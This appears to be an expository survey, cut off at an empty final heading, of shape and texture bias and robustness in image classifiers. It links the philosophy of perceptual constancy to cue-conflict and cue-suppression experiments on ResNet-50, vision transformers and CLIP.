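# Shape bias and robustness gains in vision networks from scale, language supervision and vision transformers

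## Perceptual constancy and the image classifiers in question

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "teapot" or "tabby cat", to a digital picture. Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from very large sets of example pictures. The networks of the 2010s often relied on an object's surface texture where a person would rely on its shape, and they were less accurate on pictures unlike those in their training set. Larger networks, and networks trained on pictures with captions, have since reduced both problems.

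Human vision copes well with changed conditions, partly through what psychologists call perceptual constancy. A dinner plate keeps looking round and white as a guest walks past the table and the daylight fades, even though the light reaching her eye from it changes. Some philosophers think such constancies distinguish creatures that perceive the world from those that merely react to it. This is why there is interest in whether the newer networks have acquired constancies or have only absorbed the statistics of larger and more varied image collections.

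### A tilted coin and a sheet of paper in shade

A distal property is a property of a thing in the environment, such as its shape, size or surface colour. The proximal stimulus is the pattern that reaches the sensor, which is light on the retina for an eye and pixel values for a network. An eye or a camera directly receives only the proximal stimulus.

A coin facing the eye projects a circle. When it is tilted by an angle θ, it projects approximately an ellipse whose height is cos θ times its width, so at 60 degrees the ellipse is half as tall as it is wide. People do not take the coin itself to have changed. Cohen remarks in *Perceptual Constancy* that there is an ordinary sense in which a penny tilted like this still looks round. Yet an oval disc of the right proportions, facing the eye squarely, would project the same ellipse. If r is a disc's own ratio of height to width and a is the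 ratio in the image, then a = r cos θ, and infinitely many pairs of r and θ fit any given a.

Surface colour poses the same difficulty. The light that a matt surface sends to the eye is roughly the light that falls on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. Suppose that white paper reflects 80 per cent and grey paper 20 per cent, and that direct sun delivers 100 units of light where the shade delivers 10. The white sheet in the shade then sends 8 units to the eye and the grey sheet in the sun sends 20, yet people still see which one is white. If the shade delivered 25 units, the two sheets would send the same amount of light. In general, as Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, the light that reaches the eye is a product of the illumination, the reflectance of the surface and the effect of whatever medium lies between, and the visual system has only that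 product to work with.

Vision scientists call this an inverse problem, because it requires inferring a cause from an effect that many causes could have produced. According to Cohen, the leading computational approach to colour holds that the visual system estimates the illumination and then removes it from the total, a step that the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz called "discounting the illuminant". The estimate has to rest on assumptions about what the world is usually like. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of a square table that projects a different outline from every side of the room. A table that kept changing shape could produce the same series of outlines, but such tables are very rare, and the visual system works as if the table's shape were constant.

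Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus it causes varies. The standard examples are shape constancy across changes of angle, size constancy across changes of distance, and colour constancy across changes of light. Green points out in *Structure Constancy* that representing a property "as the same" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the perceiver attributes roundness to a coin on two occasions, or it could mean that the perceiver represents the coin as having stayed round from one occasion to the next. Green calls the first weak constancy and the second strong constancy. A program that processes each photograph separately and keeps no record of the previous one could show only weak constancy across photographs.

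### Burge's condition and Schulte's account

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave constancy a much larger role in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), which asks where perception begins. Burge holds that perception differs in kind from mere registration, such as an amoeba's sensitivity to light, even though there is an anatomical continuum between the amoeba and a mammal's eye. According to Begby's (2010) review, also titled *Origins of Objectivity*, registration is a state that science can explain by what happens at the creature's surface. Calling the amoeba's response "accurate" or "mistaken" would add nothing to the explanation. Science cannot explain a perceptual state, however, without mentioning what it represents and the conditions under which it would be correct.

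Burge proposes that constancies distinguish perception from mere sensory registration. As Adams and Maher reconstruct it, the argument is roughly that if a response to a square table stays the same while the retinal image changes, the visual system has separated something in the environment from something happening at the eye. The response is therefore to the table's shape in particular, so it can be right or wrong. It goes wrong when the visual system's usual assumptions fail. In the Ames room, a crooked room that looks rectangular from one peephole, a person at one end looks like a giant because the visual system treats the room as an ordinary one.

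Begby reports that Burge takes constancies to be "certainly sufficient" for perception and only conjectures that they are necessary. Adams and Maher quote a flat statement from the same page of the book that they are both. On either reading, Burge holds that constancies are sufficient, so a network that had them would count as perceiving on his view. A network without them could still count as perceiving if constancies are not necessary. Philosophers dispute both sufficiency and necessity, and Adams and Maher themselves reject sufficiency.

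Burge adds that a perceptual system can meet this condition without containing the principles it obeys. According to Begby, Burge compares the regularities that lead from retinal stimulation to perception with Kepler's laws, which the solar system follows without representing them. We should therefore not expect to find the equation for a tilted disc inside a brain, and its absence from a network would not show that the network fails the condition.

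Second, Burge holds that a perceptual system represents a fairly small stock of attributes, such as shape, brightness and colour, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup depends on capacities beyond the perceptual system proper. Image classifiers output labels like "piano" and "teacup". The label "teapot" is therefore at best indirect evidence about whether anything inside the network represents the pot's shape.

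The philosopher Peter Schulte thinks the debate over Burge's condition has gone ahead without a clear enough idea of what constancies are. *The nature of perceptual constancies* (Schulte, 2021) argues that the standard definitions fall short and builds a general account from the paradigm cases. In his earlier formulation from 2018, as Balthazar reports it, a constancy state tracks a property by staying the same as long as the property does, even while conditions inside or outside the perceiver alter the proximal stimulus.

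In Schulte's example, certain cells in a toad's visual system fire when something small and elongated moves along its own length, as a worm does, and the toad then usually snaps at it. A strip of cardboard works as well as a worm. The cells fire at an object one centimetre high both when it covers 2 degrees of the visual field and when it covers 32 degrees, which works out to distances of about 29 centimetres and just under 2 centimetres. The occasions on which the cells fire have the object and its real size in common, but no single retinal pattern. Schulte concludes that the cells have the function of responding to the object rather than to any particular image of it.

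Balthazar adds that Schulte's argument needs a past in which the proximal stimulus varied. If a species' ancestors had lived under one unchanging light, a given surface colour would always have sent the same light to the eye. The animals might have had the machinery for colour constancy without ever having used it. The surface and the pattern of light would have been present equally often in their history, so nothing would favour the surface as what their visual states are about. The range of conditions that shaped a system therefore matters, as well as what the system can do now.

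Schulte's definition is similar to Burge's but easier to apply to a machine. Burge's uses the word "represent", and no measurement directly shows whether a network represents something. Schulte's relies on tracking, which an experimenter can test for by changing the angle or the light and checking what stays the same.

Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, disputes the traditional view that vision recovers fixed properties of objects. She argues that constancy is a capacity to track unchanging relations, either within the scene or between the scene and the perceiver, and that patterns of change over time specify those relations. Perceivers can often produce these changes by moving. A classifier of still photographs gets no such patterns, so on Buccella's view it would be a poor candidate for constancy from the start, whereas the traditional view leaves the question open to experiment.

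### Stable output without constancy

A system is invariant to a set of input changes if its output stays the same across them, whatever the mechanism. Perceptual constancy requires some invariance, but a system can be highly invariant without having any constancy.

A detector that prints "coin" whenever it finds a copper-coloured patch will print "coin" for a tilted coin at every angle until the coin is edge-on. Over that range, its output is perfectly invariant to tilt. But it also prints "coin" for a copper square, which shows that it ignores the outline, so it never resolves the ambiguity of the ellipse that a tilted coin projects. A broken detector that printed "coin" for every picture would be even more invariant.

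A test for constancy must therefore check that the output holds steady when the proximal stimulus changes but the distal property does not, and that it changes when the distal property does, even if the proximal stimulus stays much the same. Research on frogs shows why both checks matter. Early investigators found retinal cells, later nicknamed "bug detectors", that respond to small dark spots moving across the retina. Later experimenters, in work that Schulte summarises and Adams and Maher quote, varied the size of the spot independently of the size of the object. Frogs usually showed no feeding response to large, distant objects, which cast small spots, but did respond to small objects very close to them, which cast large spots. The frogs were responding to real size, which tests could not have shown if small spots always came from small objects.

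Stability also does not count as constancy when the variation hardly affects the property being judged. If a system judges outline alone, its judgement stays the same when the tint of the light changes, because tint hardly affects outline. Shape constancy requires stable judgements under changes that make shape hard to recover, such as a change of viewing angle.

Human constancy involves more than responding in the same way under different conditions. Cohen gives the example of a coffee cup half in shadow. People see it as one colour all over, in some sense, but they also see where the shadow falls, which they could not do if they responded identically to both halves. Cohen also describes a 1986 experiment by Arend and Reeves in which subjects adjusted a patch of colour under one light to match a patch under another. The same subjects made large adjustments when told to match hue and saturation,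 but very small ones when told to make the patches look as if they were cut from the same piece of paper. They had access both to the colour of the surface and to the difference the lighting made. A system that discarded lighting information would fail the hue and saturation task.

Hatfield (2009), in *On Perceptual Constancy*, reviews laboratory findings and concludes that people usually fall short of full constancy for both spatial properties and colour. It would therefore be unfair to demand perfect stability of a network. Hatfield also distinguishes how a thing looks from how the perceiver categorises it, though the two commonly go together. A person may know that railway tracks are parallel while they appear to converge. This distinction is important for classifiers because they output only a category.

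### What an image classifier takes in and puts out

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels with three numbers for each, one for red, one for green and one for blue. Classifiers commonly work on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so that the whole proximal stimulus is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and applies some simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score z for every class on a fixed list, and the network turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

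p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training starts from random weights. For each of millions of examples, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to make that label more probable. This procedure favours any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, and it contains no separate instruction to recover the object's shape.

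Much of this research used examples from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators gathered with the help of online workers, who checked the labels. The standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs, and 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. "ImageNet accuracy" usually means the share of validation photographs for which the network's top answer is correct.

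A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the whole image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, that responds strongly wherever the local pattern matches it. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and spots of colour. Each later layer filters the responses of the layer before it, so it covers larger areas and more complicated patterns. Because the same filters are applied everywhere, a cat that moves to the left of the frame produces much the same responses further to the left. Later layers also pool responses across positions. Both features help keep the output stable when an object moves within the picture, but the design includes nothing comparable for a change of viewing angle. ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers, is the usual point of comparison in this field.

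A vision transformer (ViT), which Google researchers introduced in 2020, first cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of the usual size gives 196. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about where the patch came from. It then applies attention, which computes how much weight each patch should give to each of the others and updates the patch with a weighted mixture of information from them all. A patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas in a CNN that influence has to build up through many layers. The transformer has less built into it about nearness and position than a CNN, so it has to learn more of this from its examples.

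For a new task, engineers usually take a network that has already been trained on a large dataset and train it further on a narrower one, which is called fine-tuning. To identify bird species, for example, they might start with a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that outputs a score for each species, and continue training on photographs of birds. The network keeps much of what it learned earlier, but not necessarily all of it.

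The training distribution is the kinds of image in the training set and their proportions, regardless of how many images there are. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between that mix and the test images. Suppose a network has learned "teapot" from colour photographs taken in well-lit kitchens. Testing it on photographs of teapots at dusk, or on pencil sketches of teapots, would be a distribution shift. The correct label would still be "teapot", but the pixels would be very different from those in training.

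The two shifts test different things, though. At dusk the pot keeps its colour and shape while the light from it changes, the situation that defines constancy. In the sketch, the distal object is a sheet of paper with pencil marks, and a network that labels it "teapot" has transferred a category from one kind of depiction to another. A score for accuracy under distribution shift may mix both kinds of success.

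Suppose a network's labels follow shape when shape and texture conflict, and it stays accurate on sketches, dusk photographs and other kinds of image missing from its training set. Would that be enough to meet the constancy condition, which requires the network to represent an object's shape or colour as the same while the pixels vary?

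## Measuring shape bias with conflicting cues

Claims that a network follows shape or texture mostly go back to one experiment. Researchers had usually explained CNNs as assembling edges into parts and parts into whole objects, but some results did not fit this explanation. Networks did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape and lose its texture. BagNets, CNNs restricted to small patches of the picture and unable to relate distant patches to one another, did surprisingly well on ImageNet. A BagNet with patches nine pixels wide had the correct class among its top five answers for 70 per cent of the photographs, against 93 per cent for ResNet-50. That experiment, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested whether ordinary CNNs also rely on texture.

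The first tests used silhouettes and edge drawings, which people recognised much better than the networks did. But the networks had never trained on drawings, so distribution shift could have caused the gap. A fairer test needed images that looked more like photographs and combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, both spread evenly over 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. For an animal, the texture was typically a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was a picture of many copies, such as dozens of bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks labelled correctly, so that later mistakes could not be due to unrecognisable source images.

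They then merged the pictures by style transfer, a method that adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained CNN responds to it in a chosen way. To keep the cat's shape, the program makes the network's responses at each position resemble its responses to the cat photograph. To add the elephant's skin, it also matches how strongly pairs of filters respond together over the whole picture. If F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p, the quantity to match for filters i and j is

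G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

The sum runs over all positions, so it records which small patterns occur together but not where. The result is a cue-conflict image, in this case one with a cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled skin.

The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, or 1,280 in all. Eighty of these take their shape and texture from the same category, so they contain no conflict and don't count toward the score.

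Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second. A burst of visual noise followed, to limit further processing in the brain, and they then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers converted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. An answer counted as a shape decision if it matched the category of the outline and as a texture decision if it matched the category of the surface. All other answers dropped out, and the score was

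shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The other three CNNs ranged from 17.2 per cent (VGG-16) to 42.9 per cent (AlexNet). Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The ordinary network had the same architecture, so its low score came from its training rather than from a limit on what a CNN can learn. The nine-pixel BagNet reached only 10 per cent top-five accuracy on the repainted pictures, which indicates that the repainting removed most of the local clues.

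Shape bias became the standard measure for comparing how much networks and people rely on shape over texture, and researchers still report it for models as large as Google's ViT-22B.

### Different networks with the same score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a network recognises anything. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names the shape category for 8 per cent of the images and the texture category for 2 per cent. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80 per cent. A network that names the shape for 80 per cent of the images and the texture for 20 per cent has the same shape bias, although the first network names neither category for 90 per cent of the images.

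For real networks, the ratio leaves out many images. When Kim and colleagues accepted only a network's top answer from the full list of 1,000 classes, ImageNet CNNs matched the shape of 4 per cent of the images on average and the texture of 21 per cent, so three-quarters of the images did not count towards the ratio. Geirhos and colleagues had noticed this problem and plotted the share of usable answers next to the bias. They remarked that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Later papers often quote the ratio without the share of usable answers.

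Because shape bias is a ratio, it can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures and no better at recognising shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that several training methods known to raise shape bias gave little or no improvement on a separate test of whole-object shape.

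Papers also differ in how they combine scores from the 16 categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but reports the median category score. If a network scores 10 per cent in seven categories, 20 per cent in two and 90 per cent in the other seven, its median is 20 per cent and its mean is about 46 per cent. Comparing scores across papers can therefore mislead even when every count is correct.

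### Backgrounds and buttons

Style transfer spreads the elephant texture over the whole image, including the background, whereas a real elephant's skin stops at the edge of the animal. A CNN that adds up local evidence from every position therefore gets far more evidence for an elephant than it would from a photograph of an oddly coloured cat.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, measured how much the background matters by fading it to white in steps. They adapted their procedure from word-learning experiments in which a child sees an unfamiliar object with a made-up name, then chooses whether the name also applies to something of the same shape or something of the same texture. For networks, they counted a shape decision if activity in the layer just before the output for the original image was closer to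 the activity for the shape match than for the texture match.

An ImageNet ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2 per cent of trials with the full textured background and in slightly more than half on a white background. The vision transformers, including CLIP (OpenAI's model trained on images with captions), reached 70 to 80 per cent, as did a CNN trained on video from a camera on a young child's head.

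However, an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong shape bias, which casts doubt on what the procedure measures. The shape match had the same outline in the same place as the image it was compared with, so overlapping pixels could have made the network's responses to the two similar. When Tartaglini and colleagues used unfamiliar shapes and scattered them across the frame, the untrained ResNet-50 fell to about chance, and the trained ResNet-50, ViT and CLIP all made more shape decisions than their untrained counterparts. Some trained models still favoured texture when the shapes were large. The researchers concluded that no single test seems enough to characterise a model's shape bias.

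People saw the same images and still answered by shape, so the background cannot explain the human result. The response screen might explain some of it, because its 16 icons were essentially small silhouettes. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that a person who noticed both the cat and the elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because the cat icon looked like the picture.

### Removing one cue at a time

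A network may follow one cue when cues conflict but depend on another when they agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore used ordinary photographs, where the cues agree, and measured how much accuracy fell when they weakened one cue at a time.

They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

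- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons, and they could also answer "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone.

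| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28 per cent after the finer shuffle. If it had relied only on patches of texture, the shuffle should have done little harm, because the patches all remained. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs depend chiefly on local shape, the contours of parts.

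CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour removal, where EfficientNet, a CNN, was marginally closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that CLIP is closer to people because it was trained with captions. That explanation is less certain because DeiT, which was trained without captions, came within three percentage points of CLIP in every column.

The headline comparison of 80 with 28 per cent is weaker than it looks, because the two alterations were not equally severe. The researchers found that the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape signal. A network might well lose more accuracy if the filter removed four-fifths of the texture signal, as the shuffle did with shape. The researchers acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it, and that filtering and shuffling can introduce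 artefacts.

One such artefact is the grid of false edges where the shuffled squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54 per cent, and full shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. Losing shape therefore does lower performance, but some of the drop that looks like dependence on shape is sensitivity to unfamiliar lines. Modern training recipes often erase or paste over parts of the training pictures, which may have prepared the better-performing networks for this kind of damage.

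The choice of photographs and categories also favoured high scores. Most photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and 16 broad categories require few fine distinctions. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50's average relative accuracy was 62 per cent with texture weakened and 24 per cent with local shape disrupted. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more, but texture matters considerably more than the 16-category result suggests.

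Some of the disagreement between the two papers is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture of many bottles is a texture even though it is full of bottle outlines. Burgert and colleagues would count those outlines as local shape. A network that recognises bottle necks wherever they occur could therefore count as texture-biased under the first definition and as dependent on local shape under the second.

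### Separate cues and a score based on rank

To test whether people could recognise both cues in the cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape category and the texture category of each image. Participants named the shape correctly 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent.

They also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

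where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

Given the second figure, the human shape bias of 96 per cent may come partly from textures that people could not identify. Someone who sees a cat covered in an unidentifiable grey pattern can name only one category. However, the 22 raters were an informal sample, recruited through a laboratory and its members' acquaintances.

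REFINED-BIAS, the replacement that Kim and colleagues built, presents shape and texture in separate images. For shape, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. The researchers chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The set has 300 images per category, or 6,000 in total. People agreed much better on these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

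The new score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. If r_i is that position for image i, and N is the number of images, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

Three images whose correct labels rank first, second and hundredth contribute 1, 1/2 and 1/100, giving a sensitivity of about 0.50. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for the shape images and the texture images, and define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. A network that recognises little has two low sensitivities, even if its shape preference equals that of a much better network.

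The nine-pixel BagNet is a useful check because it cannot relate distant contours. Its shape sensitivity was 0.05 and its texture sensitivity was 0.72. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it had almost no preference on these images.

A ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training is an example of the shrinking denominator. Adversarial training trains the network on images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes. In the strongest setting of one version of this method, shape bias on the old test rose from 22 to 74 per cent. Yet on the new images, the network became worse at recognising both shape and texture, as its shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.50.

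Kim and colleagues also tested two families of large vision transformers. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, trained here on about two billion captioned web images, and DINOv2 is Meta's model trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. The researchers kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. On the new images, all three models in each family had a statistically significant shape preference. On the old test, all three DINOv2 models did, but only one OpenCLIP model. The DINOv2 results show that a network can develop a preference for shape without captions. In both families, models with higher sensitivity to shape and texture were also more accurate on ImageNet, although three models per family are too few to establish a trend.

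The new benchmark also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking whether it matched their expectations, such as that training on repainted pictures should raise shape preference and that adversarial training should not change it. Someone who thinks adversarial training encourages the use of shape would see the same result as a fault in the benchmark. When Kim and colleagues repeated the check with categories that are not distinctive in either shape or texture, none of the four training strategies that should have raised shape preference did so significantly. The results therefore apply, at most, to objects with a distinctive shape or texture.

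White contours on black also reintroduce the distribution shift that led Geirhos and colleagues to stop using drawings. ImageNet CNNs recognised 46 per cent of the new shape images on average, far more than in the cue-conflict set, but a network trained on many line drawings would have an advantage unrelated to any general ability to recognise shape. Because the two cues never appear together, "preference" here means only that a network is better at recognising one kind of picture than the other, which doesn't show which cue would determine its answer if the two conflicted.

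### Claims that hold across the tests

ImageNet CNNs give much more weight than people do to a texture that contradicts an outline, but the claim that "CNNs are biased towards texture" is too broad. The standard ResNet-50 follows texture when a foreign texture fills the whole frame, splits its choices almost evenly between shape and texture when the background is white, and recognises contours and surfaces equally well when it gets them separately. The exact size of the gap between CNNs and people is uncertain because the icons and the poorly recognisable textures may have affected it, but these two effects would have to be very large to account for a difference of 74 percentage points.

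The gap between people and the standard ResNet-50 also appears in the test by Burgert and colleagues, which used neither icons nor style transfer. After the finer shuffle, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy and the network kept 28 per cent. People appear to manage with whichever cues remain, whereas the network fails when its usual cues are damaged, so the result does not imply that people use shape less.

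The evidence that training can change how much a CNN uses shape is stronger, because several methods led to the same conclusion. Training on repainted pictures raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, and a modern training recipe raised its accuracy after the finer shuffle from 28 to 62 per cent. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite images, where fields and housing estates differ mainly in surface pattern, it relied more on texture and less on local shape.

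However, which kinds of training appear to help depends on the test. One modern recipe for ResNet-50 raised shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83 in measurements by Kim and colleagues, while its shape bias on the cue-conflict images fell from 22 to 21 per cent. Anyone using only the older cue-conflict score would have concluded that the recipe did nothing for shape. A difference of a few points in shape bias is therefore weak evidence of which of two networks uses shape better.

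Quite different procedures support the view that recent large models use shape more than the standard ResNet-50 does. The transformers that Tartaglini and colleagues tested, including CLIP, made more shape decisions on white backgrounds, and the transformers in the shuffling experiment lost less accuracy. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several such networks still separated an object from its background when the textures were random. These results do not isolate the cause, because the newer models differ from ResNet-50 in size, architecture and training data all at once.

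"Shape" in all these tests means contours in a flat picture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their cues may not fully capture three-dimensional geometry or how an object's appearance depends on viewpoint. The cue-conflict images have the same limitation, because each outline comes from a single photograph and the tests don't check whether the network gives the same answer when the object is turned. A network could reach a shape bias of 100 per cent by matching outlines to those in its training set and might still be unable to tell a tilted coin from an oval disc that faces the camera.

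## Vision transformers and scale

Many researchers first looked to architecture to explain why recent large models use shape more, because vision transformers and CNNs differ in how far information travels across the image.

### How attention connects distant patches

In every layer, a vision transformer multiplies each patch's list of numbers, or vector, by three sets of learned weights to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that patch i gives to patch j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

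a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the patches. The layer then updates patch i with the weighted mixture Σ_j a_ij v_j. If one of three patches has a matching score of 2 and the other two have 0, it gets about 79 per cent of the weight and the others about 11 per cent each.

The attention formula does not include the distance between patches, so even a transformer's first layer can relate an elephant's trunk to its hind leg. In a CNN whose 3 × 3 filters move one pixel at a time, each output after n layers depends on a region only 2n + 1 pixels wide, which is 21 pixels after ten layers. Real CNNs shrink the image along the way, so their late layers cover most of it, but they combine distant parts only after earlier layers have summarized local patterns. A CNN also applies the same filters to every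 image, whereas a transformer computes new attention weights for each one.

Researchers expected attention to favour shape because an outline depends on how distant parts relate to each other, while a texture such as wrinkled skin looks much the same in any patch. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) describe the other half of the argument, that a CNN's local connections can lose global context and encourage it to classify by texture.

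Attention allows a transformer to compare distant parts of an image, but does not ensure that it will. Tuli and colleagues note that attention layers can also learn to behave like convolutional ones. The attention formula also ignores where patches are in the image, so the transformer depends on position information added at the start. If training did little to encourage the use of that information, the transformer could treat a picture as an unordered collection of patches, much as a BagNet does.

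### Early comparisons with ResNet-50

Tuli and colleagues found that four vision transformers had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 from Google's BiT family. The choice of training pictures cannot explain the difference, because all five networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million pictures, and then on the standard version. However, even the smallest transformer had more than three times as many weights as the ResNet.

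*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks of nearly equal size, a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and a DeiT-S transformer with 22 million. Both were trained on standard ImageNet, and the transformer again had the higher shape bias. However, transformers are usually trained on more heavily distorted images than the traditional ResNet-50, and some distortions also raise shape bias in CNNs.

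The paper also claims that transformers can recognise shape about as well as people do, based on a DeiT-S trained on the repainted version of ImageNet. This model had a shape bias of 93 per cent, but it correctly labelled only 52.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training on repainted images had already given a ResNet-50 a high shape bias, so most of the near-human score probably came from the training images.

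Naseer and colleagues then tried to get both kinds of information from one transformer. A transformer normally has one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches and is used to classify the image. They added a second token and trained it to imitate a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. The class token gave 75.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a shape bias of 39 per cent, while the new token gave 67.7 per cent accuracy and a shape bias of 47 per cent. A single network can therefore have two shape biases, depending on which token the experimenter reads. A low shape bias describes the network's answers, and the network may encode more about shape than those answers use.

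Other results in the paper fit poorly with the idea that transformers rely on whole outlines. Shuffling an image's patches destroys the outline, yet DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than CNNs did. Transformers without position information still did reasonably well. With half the patches blacked out, DeiT-S labelled 70 per cent of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1 per cent.

The blackout comparison favours transformers because the black squares lined up with their patches. The transformer lost some patches completely but kept the others intact, whereas the CNN's filters passed over hundreds of false edges. The transformer had the same advantage in the shuffling experiment, where its accuracy peaked when the shuffled squares were exactly the size of its patches. Even so, a network that needed the complete outline could not have done this well. DeiT seems good at using whatever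 parts remain, which is a different skill from recognising the whole object.

Patch size also affects shape bias. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that transformers with 32-pixel patches chose the shape category more often than those with 16-pixel patches, although larger patches brought no such advantage on ordinary photographs. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) found the same for DeiT. The reach of attention cannot explain this effect, because attention spans the whole picture at either patch size.

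The first of these papers suggests that a larger patch preserves more of the object's shape. The loss of detail in larger patches may also matter. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, which the common ViT-B model compresses into a vector of 768 numbers. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains exactly 768 numbers, so the vector can hold all of them.

More recently, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* found that transformers separated objects from backgrounds by shape whether they were trained with labels, without labels or with captions, so no single training method accounts for the ability. The study tested only transformers, so it is unclear whether a modern CNN would do the same.

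*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested whether a transformer's preference for shape helps it classify images when little besides shape remains. The method alters small photographs so that one CNN still labels them correctly, although their texture no longer resembles the original and only some of their edges survive. The researchers predicted that a transformer would use these edges better than a second CNN. Except under the mildest alterations, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than the second CNN did. The second CNN may have had an advantage because the images were tuned to a CNN, but the result is still evidence against treating shape bias as a general ability to recognize contours.

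### Matched transformers and CNNs

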